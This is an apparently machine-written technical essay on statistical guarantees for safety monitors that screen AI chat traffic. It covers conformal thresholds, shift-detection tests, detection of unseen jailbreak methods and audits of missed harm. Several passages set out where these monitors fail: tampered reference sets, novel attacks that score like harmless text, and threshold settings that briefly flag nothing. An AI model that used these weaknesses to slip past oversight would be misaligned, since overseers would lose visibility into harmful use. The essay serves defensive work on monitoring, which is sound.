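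This protection can greatly reduce recall. In Karne's tests, the stricter LMSYS thresholds would keep any mixture of LMSYS and WildChat prompts within 1%, but they made every monitor miss more harmful requests. A provider whose traffic resembled WildChat would miss those requests to guard against a mix it never received.

*Multi-source conformal prediction* (2026) also covers some traffic that isn't a mixture of the sources, but each kind of input must occur in at least one source. For inputs that occur in no source, no method can give an informative guarantee without further assumptions.

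### Correcting the threshold after each error

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, make no assumption about how the data change. They correct the threshold as errors occur. Applied to false alarms, the method keeps a working target a_t, which starts near the intended rate a. After each interaction, the provider computes

a_(t+1) = a_t + γ(a − err_t)

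where err_t is 1 for a false alarm and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. A false alarm makes the detector stricter, and every interaction without one makes it slightly more sensitive.

The working target can never move far outside the range from 0 to 1. Below 0 the provider flags nothing, so no false alarm can push it lower, and above 1 it flags everything. All the corrections together must therefore stay small, which means that the average error must approach a. After T interactions,

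|average error − a| ≤ (max(a₁, 1 − a₁) + γ) / (Tγ)

With a target of 0.1% and the step size of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès used, the average is within 0.01 percentage points of the target after about 2 million interactions, however the traffic changes.

That step size would be a poor choice here, because Gibbs and Candès picked it for a 10% error rate. At a 0.1% target, the first false alarm would push the working target below zero, and the provider would flag nothing for the next 800 interactions, even harmful ones. A step size of 0.00001 avoids this, but guaranteeing the same precision then takes a billion interactions, or 100 days of traffic.

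The guarantee also covers only the long-run average. A false-positive rate of zero for nine days and 1% on the tenth still averages 0.1%. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives bounds for shorter periods, and those bounds depend on how much the data change. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) describes how shrinking the step size over time lets the threshold settle at the right value if the data stay stable.

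Gibbs and Candès tested their method on stock-market volatility, where each prediction could be checked against the next prices. A safety monitor has no such automatic check. The provider can still identify false alarms by promptly reviewing every flagged interaction. But misses occur among unflagged interactions, which nobody normally reads, so the provider can't correct its recall in the same way.

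*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs labels for only a small random share of cases. The system either decides a case alone or gets its true label, as when a probe handles most requests and passes a few to a person. Each label shows how every candidate threshold would have done on that case. Over T cases, the system gets labels for an expected share of T^(−1/3), and its expected coverage falls short of the target by at most an amount of the same order.

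For 10 million interactions, that share is 0.46%, or about 46,000 labels. A shortfall of around half a percentage point would be several times a 0.1% false-alarm budget, so the method suits looser targets. The proof also assumes that the whole stream is fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover attackers who react to the system's decisions.

### Betting that the traffic has changed

Instead of adapting to a shift, a provider can use a martingale test to detect it. The test works like a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets on each new p-value. While harmless traffic is unchanged, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. After each one, the gambler's money is multiplied by

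1 + η(p − ½)

where the gambler picks η, between −2 and 2, before seeing p. With η = −1, a p-value of 0.1 turns 1 unit into 1.4, and a p-value of 0.9 turns it into 0.6. On average, the gambler neither gains nor loses. By Ville's inequality, published in 1939, the chance that the money ever reaches 1/α is then at most α, however long the game lasts. A provider that raises the alarm at 1,000 units has at most a 0.1% chance of ever raising a false one.

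If scores rise after a shift, small p-values become more common and the gambler makes money. Suppose the average p-value falls to 0.4 and the density of p-values decreases linearly. The gambler with η = −1 then reaches 1,000 units after about 115 interactions.

Older tests ranked each new score among all the earlier ones, so after a shift the changed traffic gradually became part of the comparison and began to look normal. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) follows more recent work in using a fixed reference set and reducing every bet's payoff to allow for that set's sampling error. It adds a way to divide the starting money among many gamblers who begin at different times, so that one who begins just after the shift has lost nothing during the quiet period. When the shift came after 4,000 to 8,000 unchanged cases, this method detected it two to five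 times as fast as earlier tests.

The tax also hides small changes in the average p-value. In its simplest form, with 200,000 reference interactions and 95% confidence, it cancels any change smaller than about 0.003. If the false-positive rate doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, the average may move by only 0.0005, so the test may never detect the increase. Counting flags would work much better, because the daily number would rise from about 10,000 to 20,000.

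These tests can also raise false alarms when scores depend on one another, as they do when one user sends many similar requests. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) examines how such dependence breaks exchangeability. Even a correct alarm shows only that the scores have changed. Whether to retrain or recalibrate is a separate decision, as *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* notes.

### Eight hundred constructed shifts

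Leong tested a simpler alarm on 800 streams of prompts, covering four safety classifiers, five kinds of shift, two window sizes and 20 repetitions of each combination. Each stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 shifted ones, such as paraphrased harmful requests or public jailbreaks. The alarm used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic to compare the latest 100 or 200 scores with the first window of the same size.

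Leong counted a detection only if the alarm came after the shift began and a matching stream without a shift stayed quiet. Both conditions held in 694 of the 800 cases (86.8%). Every shifted stream eventually raised an alarm, so the other 106 cases failed because of false alarms. With the shorter window, the alarm came on average about 40 prompts after the shift.

The shifts were large, because mostly harmful prompts completely replaced the harmless ones. In a simulation where only part of the stream changed, at least 20% of the prompts had to shift for the monitor to detect the change at least 80% of the time. CUSUM, which adds up small deviations over time, could detect a shift in 4% of prompts, but it took about 930 prompts to do so. A tenfold rise in harmful requests, from 0.001% to 0.01% of traffic, is far below both levels.

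Ordinary variety in harmless traffic also set off the alarm. When Leong mixed general prompts with code, creative writing and longer conversations, one classifier's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating the alarm on representative traffic brought the rate down to 2.6%. For CUSUM, two runs of the same experiment gave false-alarm rates of about 100% and 6.6% on mixed traffic, and Leong could not reconcile them. A provider therefore has to calibrate its shift alarm, like its detectors, on realistic traffic.

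### Why recall has no comparable guarantee

The guarantee on false positives depends only on harmless interactions, so an attacker who changes only harmful requests can't affect it. Bista and colleagues note that an attacker could still affect it by tampering with the reference set or changing the harmless traffic.

Recall has no such protection, because the limit that Schirmer and colleagues set on misses holds only for harmful requests that are exchangeable with the known examples. If the miss rate was 10% and the attacks have since shifted by a total variation distance of e, the new miss rate is at most 10% + e. A new attack can make e large. If it has nothing in common with the old ones, e is 1 and the detector may miss every instance.

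The stronger methods don't solve this problem. Weighting known attacks can't provide examples of an unknown one, and calibration on several collections of attacks covers only those collections and their mixtures. A recall figure therefore applies only to a particular set of attacks, and in Biswas's tests recall varied widely between types of attack.

Monitoring the detector's scores may not reveal new attacks either. Leong streamed the 22 attacks mentioned earlier through a monitor that tracks the targeted classifier's scores. Most of these attacks score like harmless text, and the monitor failed to detect them in 38 of 40 runs.

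Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, look for attacks that resemble none of the known ones. They compute a separate conformal p-value for each known attack method and raise the alarm only if recent prompts fit none of them. A Bonferroni correction would cause false alarms on known attacks, because it would raise the alarm as soon as the prompts failed to fit one method, and prompts from one known method usually don't resemble the others.

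One version, which uses only the last 12 prompts, detected 45.8% of unseen attack methods. Another, which accumulates evidence over the whole stream, detected 64.8%. Adding either version to an existing detector caught another 7 to 10 percentage points of the jailbreaks that would otherwise have succeeded. Both versions were designed for streams of attack prompts, but attacks on a public service are scattered among millions of harmless requests.

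### Auditing what nobody flagged

Reviewers find false alarms by reading flagged interactions, but a provider normally learns about a miss only if someone reports it or the harm becomes visible. To estimate the number of misses, the provider has to review a random sample of unflagged interactions.

To interpret the number of misses, the provider has to compare it with the total amount of harm. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) gives an example in which 1% of all items are relevant and an audit shows that missed relevant items make up at most 0.5% of all items. Recall could still be as low as 50%, because up to half of the relevant items could have been missed.

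Rarer harm requires much larger audits. Suppose a provider screens 10 million interactions in a day and correctly flags 90 as harmful, and reviewers find no harm in a random sample of the unflagged ones. The rule of three gives these limits at 95% confidence, assuming each review takes two minutes.

| Unflagged interactions reviewed | Harmful ones missed, at most | Recall, at least | Review time |
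|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 1,000 | 8% | 1,000 hours |
| 300,000 | 100 | 47% | 10,000 hours |
| 3,000,000 | 10 | 90% | 100,000 hours |

The provider could spread the largest audit over 100 days, at 1,000 hours a day. The audit would then measure average recall over those 100 days, so it would reveal a new attack too late.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) describes a more efficient design that Pinterest uses every day. Items with more views and higher risk scores are more likely to be sampled, but every item has some chance of selection. Dividing each item's contribution to the estimate by that chance corrects for the uneven sampling.

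Suppose an AI provider takes the 100,000 highest-scoring unflagged interactions and reviews a random 20,000 of them, along with a random 10,000 of the other 9.9 million. Each harmful interaction found in the first group then represents five, and each one found in the second represents 990. If reviewers find four in the first group and none in the second, the estimate is 20 missed harmful interactions. But the second group could still contain as many as 2,970 at 95% confidence. Weighted sampling is an efficient way to find harmful interactions that scored just below the alarm threshold, but it does little to rule out attacks that receive very low scores.

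Pinterest reduces the cost of labelling more than tenfold by using a language model. For rare harm, however, even a few mistaken labels can swamp the result. If the labelling model has a recall of r and a false-positive rate of f, the prevalence can be corrected with

true prevalence = (measured prevalence − f) / (r − f)

At a prevalence of one in a million, this subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so a tiny error in f ruins the estimate. It is better to have people check everything the model labels harmful. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the model would wrongly label about 3,000 of 3 million harmless interactions, which people could check in 100 hours. They would still not see the harm that the model missed, so if the model misses the same attacks as the detectors, the audit will find nothing wrong.

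### A guarantee that someone can check

Describing monitoring as "99.9% accurate" doesn't show that it catches any harmful interactions. If 100 of 10 million interactions are harmful, a system that never flags anything is 99.999% accurate. The description also omits how the errors divide between false alarms and misses, and which traffic and date the figure refers to.

Here is an example of a statement that another person could test.

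| Part | Statement |
|---|---|
| Unit | One user request with the model's reply |
| Population | Harmless requests to the public chat product, in the mix received from 1 to 14 November 2026 |
| Combined rule | The system flags a request if the weighted sum of three detectors' scores exceeds one threshold; the detectors and weights have not changed since 31 October |
| Rate and confidence | The system flags at most 0.1% of harmless requests, with 95% confidence |
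| Reference data | 200,000 harmless requests drawn at random from those two weeks; the threshold is the 177th highest combined score |
| Assumptions | The reference requests are independent draws from the same harmless traffic that the system now screens |
| Conditions that void it | A change to a detector, the monitored model or its instructions; a new product, language or large group of users |
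| Check | Rescore the reference set before every model update; each week, score 200,000 new random requests, review those flagged, and recalibrate if more than 240 are harmless |
| Not promised | Any level of recall; the same rate for every group of users; a rate per session; a share of correct flags |

The 95% refers to the random choice of reference requests, so the threshold is the 177th highest score rather than the 200th. This makes the average rate 0.089%.

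If the rate were exactly 0.1%, the weekly check would find about 200 false alarms, and it would find more than 240 less than once every 300 weeks on average. If the rate doubled to 0.2%, the check would find about 400. Reviewing around 200 flags takes less than seven hours a week.

The provider can publish recall separately, naming the attack set and date of the measurement, along with the latest audit's upper limit on missed harm.
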